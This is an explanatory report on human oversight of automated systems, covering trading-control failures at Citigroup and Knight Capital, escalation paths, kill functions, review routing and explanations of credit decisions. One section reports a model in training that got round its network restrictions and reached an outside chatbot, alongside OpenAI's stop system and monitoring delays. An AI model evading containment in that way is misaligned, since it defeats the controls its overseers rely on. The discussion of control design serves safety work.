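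At 09:07 the trader noticed that the firm's overall position was wrong. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, 24 times the intended amount. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

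Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total, although the PRA's share also covered wider failings since 2018. The slow selling schedule probably prevented a much larger loss. When the trader cancelled, 42 orders worth $24.6 billion were still active and no control had suspended them.

### Hard limits and warnings

A *hard limit* stops an action, and the person operating the system cannot override it. A *warning*, which the regulators call a soft block, lets that person continue. Other people may be able to override a hard limit. The override procedure in RTS 6 involves them so that the person who may have made the mistake does not decide alone whether it was one.

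Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The equivalent London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order, and Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the error. The bank also cut the limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million.

Even so, $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what Citigroup sold. If the trader had mistakenly ordered 500,000 units, the basket would have been worth about $3.8 billion and been allowed. A hard limit has to be higher than the largest order the desk might legitimately place, so many serious mistakes will fall below it. Warnings are useful for those, because a $3 billion order might be right on one day and a clear mistake on another.

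People stop reading warnings that appear too often. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits that pointed to a real fault. According to the PRA, the trader said that colleagues often received this pop-up because of market data problems. Internal auditors had also found that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate, so managers could not easily tell which warnings traders had begun to ignore.

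A control is a hard limit if it would still stop the action when the operator clicked through every box without reading it. In Citigroup's case, the only hard limits were the two limits on single orders, which let through $196 billion, and the controls in the trading software.

### How envelopes fail

Even if each of a million actions falls within preset limits, together they can produce a result that nobody would have approved. In May 2021, a client's order led Citigroup's software to send an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. The exchange noticed the odd behaviour, but the software had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it. The monitoring staff had received no alarm because the check for repeated orders was off. Four months earlier, technicians had switched off some checks that duplicated those in another system, and a software bug had disabled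 this one as well.

A cumulative cap or a throttle on repetition, if it is working, limits the harm from many actions that are each small enough to be allowed. It also has to count related actions together, because people can get round a limit on single orders by splitting them. They sometimes have good reason to do this, but it can go wrong. In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell 3.5 million shares at the same closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted two million shares of it in time, but they did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Anyone approving a limit should therefore consider what happens if it blocks only half of a transaction.

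People also loosen limits under pressure and forget to tighten them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by more than 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised this to 15%. That was reasonable, since the old setting would have interrupted a lot of ordinary trading. But nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error of May 2022. The control suspended only eight orders that morning, and the FCA found that the original setting would have suspended more. If the change had expired after a month, somebody would have had to justify renewing it.

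Over 14 months, traders in another part of the firm made about 985 unapproved changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Only 31 of these changes raised the maximum, and the traders did not know they needed approval. This looks more like confusion about who was responsible for the limit than eagerness to take risks, but people could no longer tell from the approved figure what the system could do.

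Some situations do not fit the approver's assumptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Limits on time and area alone would not settle this, because the drones are within both. The commander approved an attack on a particular formation, which has since broken up.

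An approver can reduce this problem by writing down the assumptions behind the approval and making the system stop when one of them fails. One assumption might be that the tanks are still in formation, in the drone example, or that the price feed is working, in Citigroup's case. Citigroup's warning about the basket's total value used the same index price as the field the trader checked, so it reported only that the value could not be found. A safer rule would treat an unknown value as above the limit.

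*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a formula for safeguards that fail together, which it applies to software that writes code and software that checks it. Let b be the chance that the first program makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the second misses it. The average chance that an error escapes both is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all cases and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if both programs tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the first makes errors in 1% of cases and the second misses 10% of errors on average. If their failures are unrelated, 0.1% of cases end in an undetected error. If the second program misses 60% of the errors that the first actually makes, the figure is 0.6%, six times as high. This is a good reason to enforce an envelope with simple checks that use separate data, and not with another copy of the model they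 are supposed to restrain.

The remedy works only for assumptions that software can test. A program can easily detect that a price feed has stopped, but it may not be able to tell whether a tank under a tree belongs to the formation the commander had in mind.

### Whether approving a class counts as judging

Someone who approves limits in advance never sees the individual cases, so they may not have judged any of them. A bank's head of fraud who lets software freeze 1,000 accounts a day does not know whose accounts they will be. On this view, the approval lets the bank name someone as responsible but adds no human judgement to the decision about a particular customer.

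One reply is that the approver can judge the worst case the envelope allows. The head of fraud can imagine an honest customer with a frozen account and no other money who cannot buy food that evening, and decide whether catching thieves justifies that harm. If it does not, the envelope could let customers with frozen accounts keep spending up to €50 a day. An approver who does this has considered that customer's interests, perhaps more carefully than an analyst with 24 seconds to decide and a queue of other cases. The reply fails if the approver has considered only the typical case, or if the cases differ in ways that ought to change the decision.

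Attacks on people and places differ in those ways. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to a New York Times investigation it cites, operators directed the drone towards the station, and software then selected a target there, believed to be propane tanks. The operators remain responsible, since anybody who sends an armed drone to a petrol station can foresee a result like this. But approving the location was not enough if the lawfulness of the strike depended on who was near the tanks when the drone arrived.

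Setting limits in advance is not enough when someone has a right to individual consideration, as an applicant does after contesting an automatic loan refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank's lending limits, however carefully chosen, can determine only what the software does until a person reviews the application.

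## Stopping the system and passing cases to a person

When a system reaches a limit or a monitor detects something odd, somebody has to decide whether the system may continue. Whoever designs the escalation path must decide in advance how long that person has to respond and what the system does while it waits.

### An escalation path, step by step

In the earlier refund example, a retailer's software sent money to the wrong customers at three in the morning, and the engineer could not reach a laptop before the bank collected the batch. An escalation path for those refunds might work like this:

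1. The trigger is a total. It fires when refunds in any five minutes exceed three times the usual amount for that hour.
2. As a holding action, the software keeps accepting refund requests but stops passing them to the bank.
3. An alert rings a phone, loudly enough to wake its owner.
4. The phone belongs to one named engineer, who may keep or lift the hold without asking anybody.
5. The engineer has ten minutes to acknowledge the alert and another thirty to decide.
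6. If either deadline passes, the alert goes to the head of payments by a different channel.
7. If the head of payments doesn't answer either, the hold stays in place until somebody does.
8. Refunds restart after someone has found the cause, cancelled the wrong refunds and sent a small trial batch, and a colleague who did not write the faulty code has agreed.

The hold matters most because it gives the retailer until the morning to intervene, instead of only fifteen minutes, though some customers get their money late. It has to be easy to undo, because the trigger will sometimes fire for an innocent reason, such as a surge of returns after a sale.

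The path has separate deadlines for acknowledging and deciding because the engineer might tap "seen" and fall asleep again. If the only deadline were for acknowledging, the problem would then never reach the head of payments. Restarting the system needs its own approval because everyone involved will be under pressure to get it going again, and a fault that nobody has found will recur.

### Choosing the default

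The retailer can safely stop when nobody answers, but some systems can't. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *C* the cost of letting a faulty system run until somebody responds, and *S* the cost of stopping a healthy one for the same length of time. On average it is better to stop if

p × C > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S ÷ (S + C)

Suppose a false alarm costs a trading firm $50,000 in missed business, while a real fault would cost it $10 million. The firm should then stop whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 0.5%, which means accepting up to about 200 false alarms for each real fault. This is why halting is the usual default for trading programs. Halting still carries some risk, because the firm keeps whatever it has already bought and may be halfway through a transaction that makes sense only when complete.

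On a ship with automatic missile defences, stopping a working system during an attack could kill the crew, and leaving a faulty one running could bring down an airliner. Because both errors are so serious, the threshold lies somewhere in the middle, and the ship's location determines which side of it the ship is on. The sensible default is to keep intercepting within the limits the captain approved when the ship is under attack in open water, and to hold fire when it is near a civil air route in peacetime. The captain should therefore choose the default for each watch, since one fixed at the factory would be wrong in one of those situations. Under Directive 3000.09, designers must already make a weapon break off or ask the operator when it runs out of time or area, but an alarm can also go unanswered well inside those limits.

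Many systems can do something between stopping completely and carrying on as normal. Software that pays invoices could keep paying those under €500, and a driverless car could pull over instead of stopping in the fast lane. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to halting in a "safe state", which is a better goal than just switching the system off.

The formula has two weaknesses. Nobody knows *p* for a new system, so the first default will be partly a guess. *S* and *C* can also fall on different people. A bank loses little by freezing an honest customer's account, so if it counts only its own losses, it will freeze accounts too often.

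### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software began sending unintended orders, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

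The fault was in a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which from then on would not have stopped when an order was filled.

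Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From about 8:01 until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The intervention window was long by the standards of finance, but Knight still failed the window test because the warning never reached anyone who would act on it.

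When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account that Knight used for unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

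Knight left the router connected while its technology team looked for the cause. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That exposed the old code on those servers too, and new orders set off the same fault there.

Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions, an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, and stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The losses were not even over time, however. The attempted fix probably made the later minutes worse, and the final figure depended on the prices Knight got when it sold the shares. A small position is also easier to sell without moving the price, so an early stop might have saved more than these averages suggest.

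The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technology staff clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. This seems the most useful lesson of the case. Engineers naturally want to understand a fault before they switch anything off, partly because switching off causes problems too. Knight's customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere. But a rule such as "if the unmatched account passes its limit, disconnect the router and then investigate" would have spared the team from weighing those problems while Knight lost $10 million a minute.

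Knight already had such a rule in one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the regulator's first under its market access rule.

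### Kill functions and five-second alerts

European law now requires much of what Knight lacked. Under the European Commission's RTS 6, an investment firm must have a *kill function*, an emergency control that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any market. The firm's monitoring must also generate an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average. The firm needs a process for responding as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

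The five-second limit applies only to the alert. RTS 6 sets no deadline in seconds for the person who receives it, presumably because the right response varies too much. But it requires firms to test how staff contact one another in an emergency, including out of hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in time. That test would catch an out-of-date phone number, which can prevent escalation even when the software works.

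A firm that wants to cancel only the faulty orders has to identify them. The European Commission notes that withdrawing orders works only if the firm always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Knight's staff could not trace their positions quickly, so cancelling selectively would have been little use to them, whereas cancelling every order would not have required a diagnosis.

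Cancelling open orders does not undo completed trades or prevent new orders. Power Peg kept producing orders that traded almost immediately, so at any moment there may have been few left to cancel. A firm also has to block the program from sending anything, preferably at a point the program cannot influence.

Exchanges have their own controls in case a firm's controls fail. A parallel European rule, whose British version appears in the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, requires trading venues to monitor orders in real time, generate alerts within five seconds and limit the rate of incoming orders.

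### The five-second pause

An exchange can also halt trading for everyone at once. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Staff of the SEC and the American futures regulator later found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

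Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds, but they didn't need to because the exchange had chosen the trigger, the length of the pause and the restart in advance. People were therefore over the loop rather than on it. The pause worked because the immediate problem was a shortage of buyers, who needed only a moment to come back. A five-second pause would not have helped Knight, because its router would have resumed sending the same orders.

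The pause also covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and some traded at absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Because pausing one market can leave problems in connected markets, American exchanges then agreed on common rules for pausing individual shares. Those pauses normally last five minutes, which gives a person time to look at the news and check whether an order was a mistake.

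### OpenAI's 35 seconds

AI companies have begun to build kill functions for their own research. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company has a system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI describes the system in more detail in *Control Room*.

Every research job has an identification number. Before generating anything, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring program marks it as terminated, and its later requests fail. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the check doesn't depend on the research code, which changes too often for OpenAI to trust it with a critical safety function. This is a sound choice, and blocking the router, as Knight needed to do, would have followed the same principle.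 Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

If Control Room goes down, all requests fail, which engineers call failing closed. An outage will then idle many expensive computers, but nobody's life depends on a training run, so *S* in the formula above is modest. The same default would be harder to defend for a model that a hospital was using. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate ways to take down models that serve customers.

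A fast stop is of little use if the decision to stop comes late. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a reviewer began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for roughly two and a half hours, until somebody shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run's failure to stop automatically led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

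Staff who expect a machine to stop anything dangerous may take the lack of a stop as a sign that all is well. An alert should therefore show whether the automatic stop worked, and the recipient's instructions should cover what to do if it didn't.

OpenAI had published a rule for such decisions a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule is good because it makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure. However, it gives three teams the same duty, and members of each might reasonably assume that another team is dealing with it. Giving the duty to one named person, with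 the same deadline, would be safer.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something. If the alert and the decision each take the full half-hour, the model can run for an hour before anybody orders a stop, and the 35-second halt is about 1% of the total. Speeding up alerts and decisions would therefore save much more time than reducing the halt to zero.

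OpenAI seems to have been careful about restarting. It paused training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days after the September incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Mediafax reports that OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same escape, and decided not to resume training the model involved. After another incident in July, staff had reviewed paused research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. This takes longer than restarting everything at once, but it avoids assuming that one repair has fixed every job.

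### A second authority and a lawyer's questions

Before a military strike, escalation can mean bringing in another person. The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which another officer must also authorise certain strikes that an AI system recommends. A unit could apply the rule above a chosen level of expected civilian harm, or whenever an ally's software produced the recommendation. The unit would decide the second officer's rank and role, how long they may delay the strike, and how they record their approval.

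Capping the delay makes the rule practical, but leaves very little time. In the article's ninety-second scenario, the lawyer's advice takes thirty seconds. If a second officer may use another twenty, the commander has forty left. The second officer is worth the delay only if they look at something the commander has not, because two people who read the same score on the same screen will probably make the same mistake.

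The first two questions in the legal officer's script are whether the target is lawful on evidence from outside the AI system, and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. The third is where the data came from, and the fourth is whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever standard the ally uses. The fifth is what the lawyer would ask if there were ten more seconds.

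The question about independent evidence is the most valuable, because a "no" would mean nobody had checked the machine. It is also among the hardest to answer in six seconds, so intelligence staff would need to prepare the answer before the recommendation appears. The lawyer could settle most of the question about rules of engagement before the shift begins, which would free a few seconds for the other questions.

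The Cove lets each unit decide what authority the script has. This is a serious gap, because a lawyer who answers the last question with "whether the man in the picture is the man we want" has given an excellent reason to wait, and the unit may be free to ignore it. A unit could default to not striking if any answer is missing or doubtful when time runs out. This would sometimes let a real target escape, though rarely when the target is a building, which can't move.

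Another proposal in the article has no such default. Staff would flag a recommendation for reasons such as a recent model update or training data of unknown origin. The flag would change the paperwork and trigger a later review, but the strike could still go ahead. This would help the unit learn from its mistakes, but it would not protect the people in the first building.

The article offers all these procedures as examples for units to try, and none is Australian doctrine. It ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

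### Which cases to send to a person

A business that handles thousands of cases a day has to decide which ones a person should review. It can choose by the software's confidence, the money at stake, or whether the result can be undone.

Routing by confidence sends a person the cases where the software's confidence is low. This works if the confidence scores are accurate, so that the software is wrong in about 6% of the cases it scores at 94%. It misses mistakes made with high confidence, such as the orders that Knight's router sent without signalling any uncertainty.

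Routing by value is easier to explain and audit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment above a threshold that goes through only if each of the government agencies involved has approved it. But a threshold misses large numbers of small errors, as well as decisions that matter for reasons other than money. For example, a €90 benefit payment may matter more to its recipient than a €90,000 invoice does to a supplier.

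Singapore's framework for AI agents routes actions that can't be undone, such as some deletions and payments, to a person. This is probably the best single rule for an agent with broad powers, as long as it exempts trivial actions such as sending routine emails.

The three rules can be combined. Let *p* now stand for the software's chance of being right, *L* for the loss from a mistake that nobody can recover, *r* for the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and *c* for the cost of a review. A review is worth having if

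r × (1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a six-minute review costs €5 and catches every mistake. At 99% confidence, a €200 payment has an expected loss of €2 and can go straight through, while a €20,000 payment has an expected loss of €200 and should go to a person. At 90% confidence, even the €200 payment is worth checking, because its expected loss is €20. If the business can recover half of any mistaken payment, *L* halves and fewer payments need review. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, each review prevents half as much loss. If the reviewer approves everything, *r* is zero and the review prevents no loss but still costs €5.

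The formula treats each case separately, so a business also needs a trigger based on totals, like the retailer's, for faults that affect thousands of cases at once. The formula also leaves out rights. Someone who contests an automatic loan refusal under Article 22 of the GDPR is entitled to a person's attention whether or not it saves the bank money.

### Alert floods, missing authority and approval by reflex

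Knight's 97 emails are a small example of an alert flood. They arrived at about one a minute, all from the same cause, among other automatic messages that staff were used to ignoring. A flood makes the important alert hard to find. If 200 alarms go off each day and only one is genuine, a team that spends six minutes on each needs 20 hours a day to check them all, and few teams will keep that up for long.

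The remedy is mostly tedious maintenance. Software can group alarms that have the same cause. With such grouping, Knight's staff would have received one alert with a rising count. Managers can remove alarms that nobody has acted on for months, after checking why. Messages that require action should arrive through a channel that routine messages never use.

Even a clear alert fails if its recipient can't act on it. A junior analyst who must find a director before stopping a profitable system will lose minutes, and may decide not to risk being wrong. Formal authority to stop the system helps, but staff also watch what happens to the first colleague who stops a system over a false alarm. An organisation that accepts 199 false alarms for each real one, as the trading firm above should, must not punish staff for acting on them, even when a mistaken stop is expensive.

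When cases keep coming, reviewers may also start to approve them by reflex. Blycha and colleagues propose a design for AI agents that is partly intended to prevent this. The people responsible for an agent write its limits as legal clauses that software can check, and the software checks each proposed action against those clauses. It then allows the action, denies it, forwards it to a central system that has more information, or escalates it to a person. The agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation. If the person approves, the software carries out only the exact action they saw.

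The clauses also set a maximum rate at which cases may be escalated to a person. If escalations exceed that rate, either the agent may do less on its own or a second person must also approve. The software records the name of the person who gives each approval, so that anyone who approves without thinking can be held to account.

Fixing the rate at which the system passes cases to a reviewer is a good idea because a reviewer's attention is limited. When too many cases arrive, reducing the agent's freedom is better than requiring a second approver, which would add work when people are already short of time. With a second approver, 1,000 six-minute cases would need 200 hours of review instead of 100.

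Recording reviewers' names is less certain to help. It gives them a reason to be careful, and an investigator could notice that one of them approved 400 cases in an hour. But if the employer allows 24 seconds per case, a careful reviewer will fall behind and a quick one will be blamed for mistakes. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design cannot guarantee how well a person thinks about each case.

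Their design could even make reflexive approval worse. They expect to train software on the reviewer's past decisions. This software could deny actions or ask for further approval by itself but, sensibly, could never approve anything. However, if the reviewer consistently approved some kind of action, the software could propose a permanent change to the clauses, and a single approval of that change would stop such actions from reaching a person. A bored reviewer's habit might then become a standing rule, so someone should check a sample of the past approvals before accepting the change.

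### Appeals

So far, the organisation that runs the system has decided when to stop it. Religious texts focus more on the people the system affects, and say those people should be able to appeal, challenge a decision and obtain a remedy. The texts don't specify a mechanism, such as a deadline or an official who must answer, and a church can't impose one on a bank.

An appeal can follow the same steps as any other escalation, with the affected person starting it. Suppose software stops somebody's housing benefit. Their objection could restart the payments while the appeal is pending and send the file to a named official, who has 14 days to decide. If that official doesn't answer, the file could go to a second official, and if the second doesn't answer within another 14 days, the original decision could lapse by default. That default matters more to the claimant than any other step, because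 an office that can ignore appeals without consequence has little reason to hire enough people to read them.

If payments continued during an appeal, some people would appeal only to keep receiving them. The office could limit the cost by recovering payments from those who lost, though some might already have spent the money on rent. Even so, it would be hard to justify making every honest claimant go without money to spare the office the work of answering appeals.

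An appeal also requires that the affected person can still make it and that the harm can be remedied, as with a customer's frozen account. Someone killed by a strike cannot appeal, so somebody else has to challenge a lethal decision before the weapon fires. This may be the strongest practical argument for The Cove's second officer.

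## What the person must be shown

An analyst receiving an alarm, a customer appealing a decision and an investigator arriving months later may all want to know why a system acted as it did, but they need different answers.

Suppose a bank's fraud software usually freezes about 15 accounts an hour at night, but one night it freezes 90 between two and three o'clock, just under its hourly limit of 100. The analyst on duty has a few minutes to decide whether to pause the software, and needs to know the state of the system: what has changed, whether the data feeds are working, the confidence level of its decisions and what staff can still undo. The reasons behind each freeze would be less useful. If a location service has failed, the software might list "login from an unfamiliar country" as the reason 84 times, and an analyst reading the cases one by one could find every reason plausible and miss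 the common cause.

When a bank blocks a customer's payment for petrol, the customer needs to see the factors behind that decision in enough detail to dispute them, not the status of a location service. If the bank says "you logged in from Brazil at 02:14", a customer who was at home in Ghent can object at once, which they couldn't do if told only of "suspicious activity". The bank may have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a thief could learn from them which behaviour to avoid.

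The investigator needs the full causal history, including which data arrived, which software version handled it, what appeared on the analyst's screen and what the analyst then did. This history could take weeks to read, but without it nobody can tell whether the analyst had a fair chance of spotting the fault.

### Understanding the system and explaining the case

The rules differ in whether they require somebody to understand the system in general or to receive an explanation of a particular case.

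Article 13 of the EU's AI Act mostly concerns the system as a whole rather than its individual decisions. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Information that helps explain the output is required only "where applicable". A lender could therefore receive an excellent manual and still be unable to say why the software gave one applicant a bad score.

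*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in an individual decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. The organisation that made the decision must give the explanation, so a bank can't refer the applicant to its software supplier instead.

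It is not clear whether people can already use this right. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the EU has postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 13 but not Article 86, which suggests that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to any system.

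The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), calling for deployers to give people an explanation without waiting for a request, and for people to be able to complain if they don't get one. This would help people who don't know that an AI system was involved in their refusal.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's highest court, read this as including both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result. In February 2025 the court itself held, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula does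 not satisfy that right.

The explanations that American credit law requires are almost entirely about the individual decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it never has to describe how its model works.

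Military texts tend to focus on explaining the system rather than its individual decisions. NATO's principles call for AI that is understandable and traceable. The Pentagon's 2020 principles use "traceable" to mean that the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods and data. Directive 3000.09 also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status, which is close to what the bank's analyst needs. None of these provisions specifically requires the software to show a commander why it picked one truck out of forty. A commander could understand how the software recognises trucks in general and still be unable to judge whether it is right about this one.

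Leo XIV objects that opaque internal processes make it harder to assign responsibility and correct errors. He wants people to be able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it and, when necessary, repair the harm. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* notes that the encyclical mentions decisions about credit, employment and public services. A duty to justify a decision is stricter than a duty to explain it. A lender can explain refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's postcode, but to justify the refusal it would also have to argue that a postcode is a fair reason.

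### What a feature attribution tells an applicant

A *feature attribution* divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to determine how players should share their joint winnings.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. The model uses only two inputs, debt and time in the current job. Ana has a large debt and a new job, and the model puts her risk at 30%. To find out how much each input contributed, the lender runs the model again with average figures in place of hers:

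| | Average time in job | Ana's time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Average debt | 10% | 14% |
| Ana's debt | 18% | 30% |

Starting from the average applicant, Ana's debt raises the risk by 8 percentage points, and her new job then adds 12. In the other order, the job adds 4 points and the debt adds 16. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over all possible orders:

debt: (8 + 16) ÷ 2 = 12 points

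time in job: (12 + 4) ÷ 2 = 8 points

Together they account for the whole difference between the average applicant's 10% and Ana's 30%. Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so SHAP, a popular tool based on this method, uses shortcuts and estimates.

The lender can now tell Ana that debt was the main reason for the refusal. But this attribution can be accurate even when the refusal is wrong, because it describes only what the model did with the figures it received. It would be the same if the debt belonged to another woman with the same name and the credit agency had mixed up their files. It would also be the same if the model had learned a false lesson about new jobs from a year of unusual lay-offs.

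The reason can still help Ana, because if she reads "large debt" and has no debt, she knows what to dispute. But the lender's reviewer, who has never met her, may find it convincing.

The attribution also doesn't show what would have got Ana the loan, which she would probably want to know. According to the table, either an average debt (14%) or an average time in her job (18%) would have been enough. An explanation that describes what would have changed the result is called a *counterfactual* explanation. It too describes the model, and doesn't guarantee that the lender will use the same model when she applies again.

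Attributions also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary to Regulation B allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have a risk of 19%, with debts almost as large as Ana's but more time in their jobs. Replacing their debt with Ana's raises the risk to 21%, and replacing their time in the job with hers raises it to 26%. Her debt now accounts for (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3 points and her time in the job for (9 + 7) ÷ 2 = 8 points, so her time in the job has become the main reason. Both answers are honest, but an applicant who receives only one could spend a year paying off a debt when waiting a few months in the same job would have helped more.

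Leo XIV warns that a veneer of neutrality and objectivity makes it difficult to raise objections. A neat list of percentage points could easily add to that veneer. The EDPS is concerned that explanation tools in general tend to clarify routine decisions but may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where oversight matters most.

A model that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules or a decision tree, avoids some of these problems. The EDPS notes that many scholars recommend such models for high-stakes decisions. A reviewer could then follow the rule that led to Ana's refusal instead of relying on an estimate of each input's share. The reviewer would still have to find out whose debt it was.

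Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not fully explain the decision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An organisation that uses such a model should therefore show its reviewers the documents the model used, the actions it took, and other evidence they can check without relying on the model's own account.

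### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people who can see a system's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad, as many designers hope they will.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice. Participants got either a single combined recommendation or a separate one for each type of data. Some participants in each group also got a plain-language explanation. The explanations increased "appropriate reliance" (following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong) by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 with separate advice.

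The only clear improvement came when the AI was right. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations could still have had a modest effect, plausibly anywhere from lowering the odds of overriding wrong advice by 31% to raising them by 20%.

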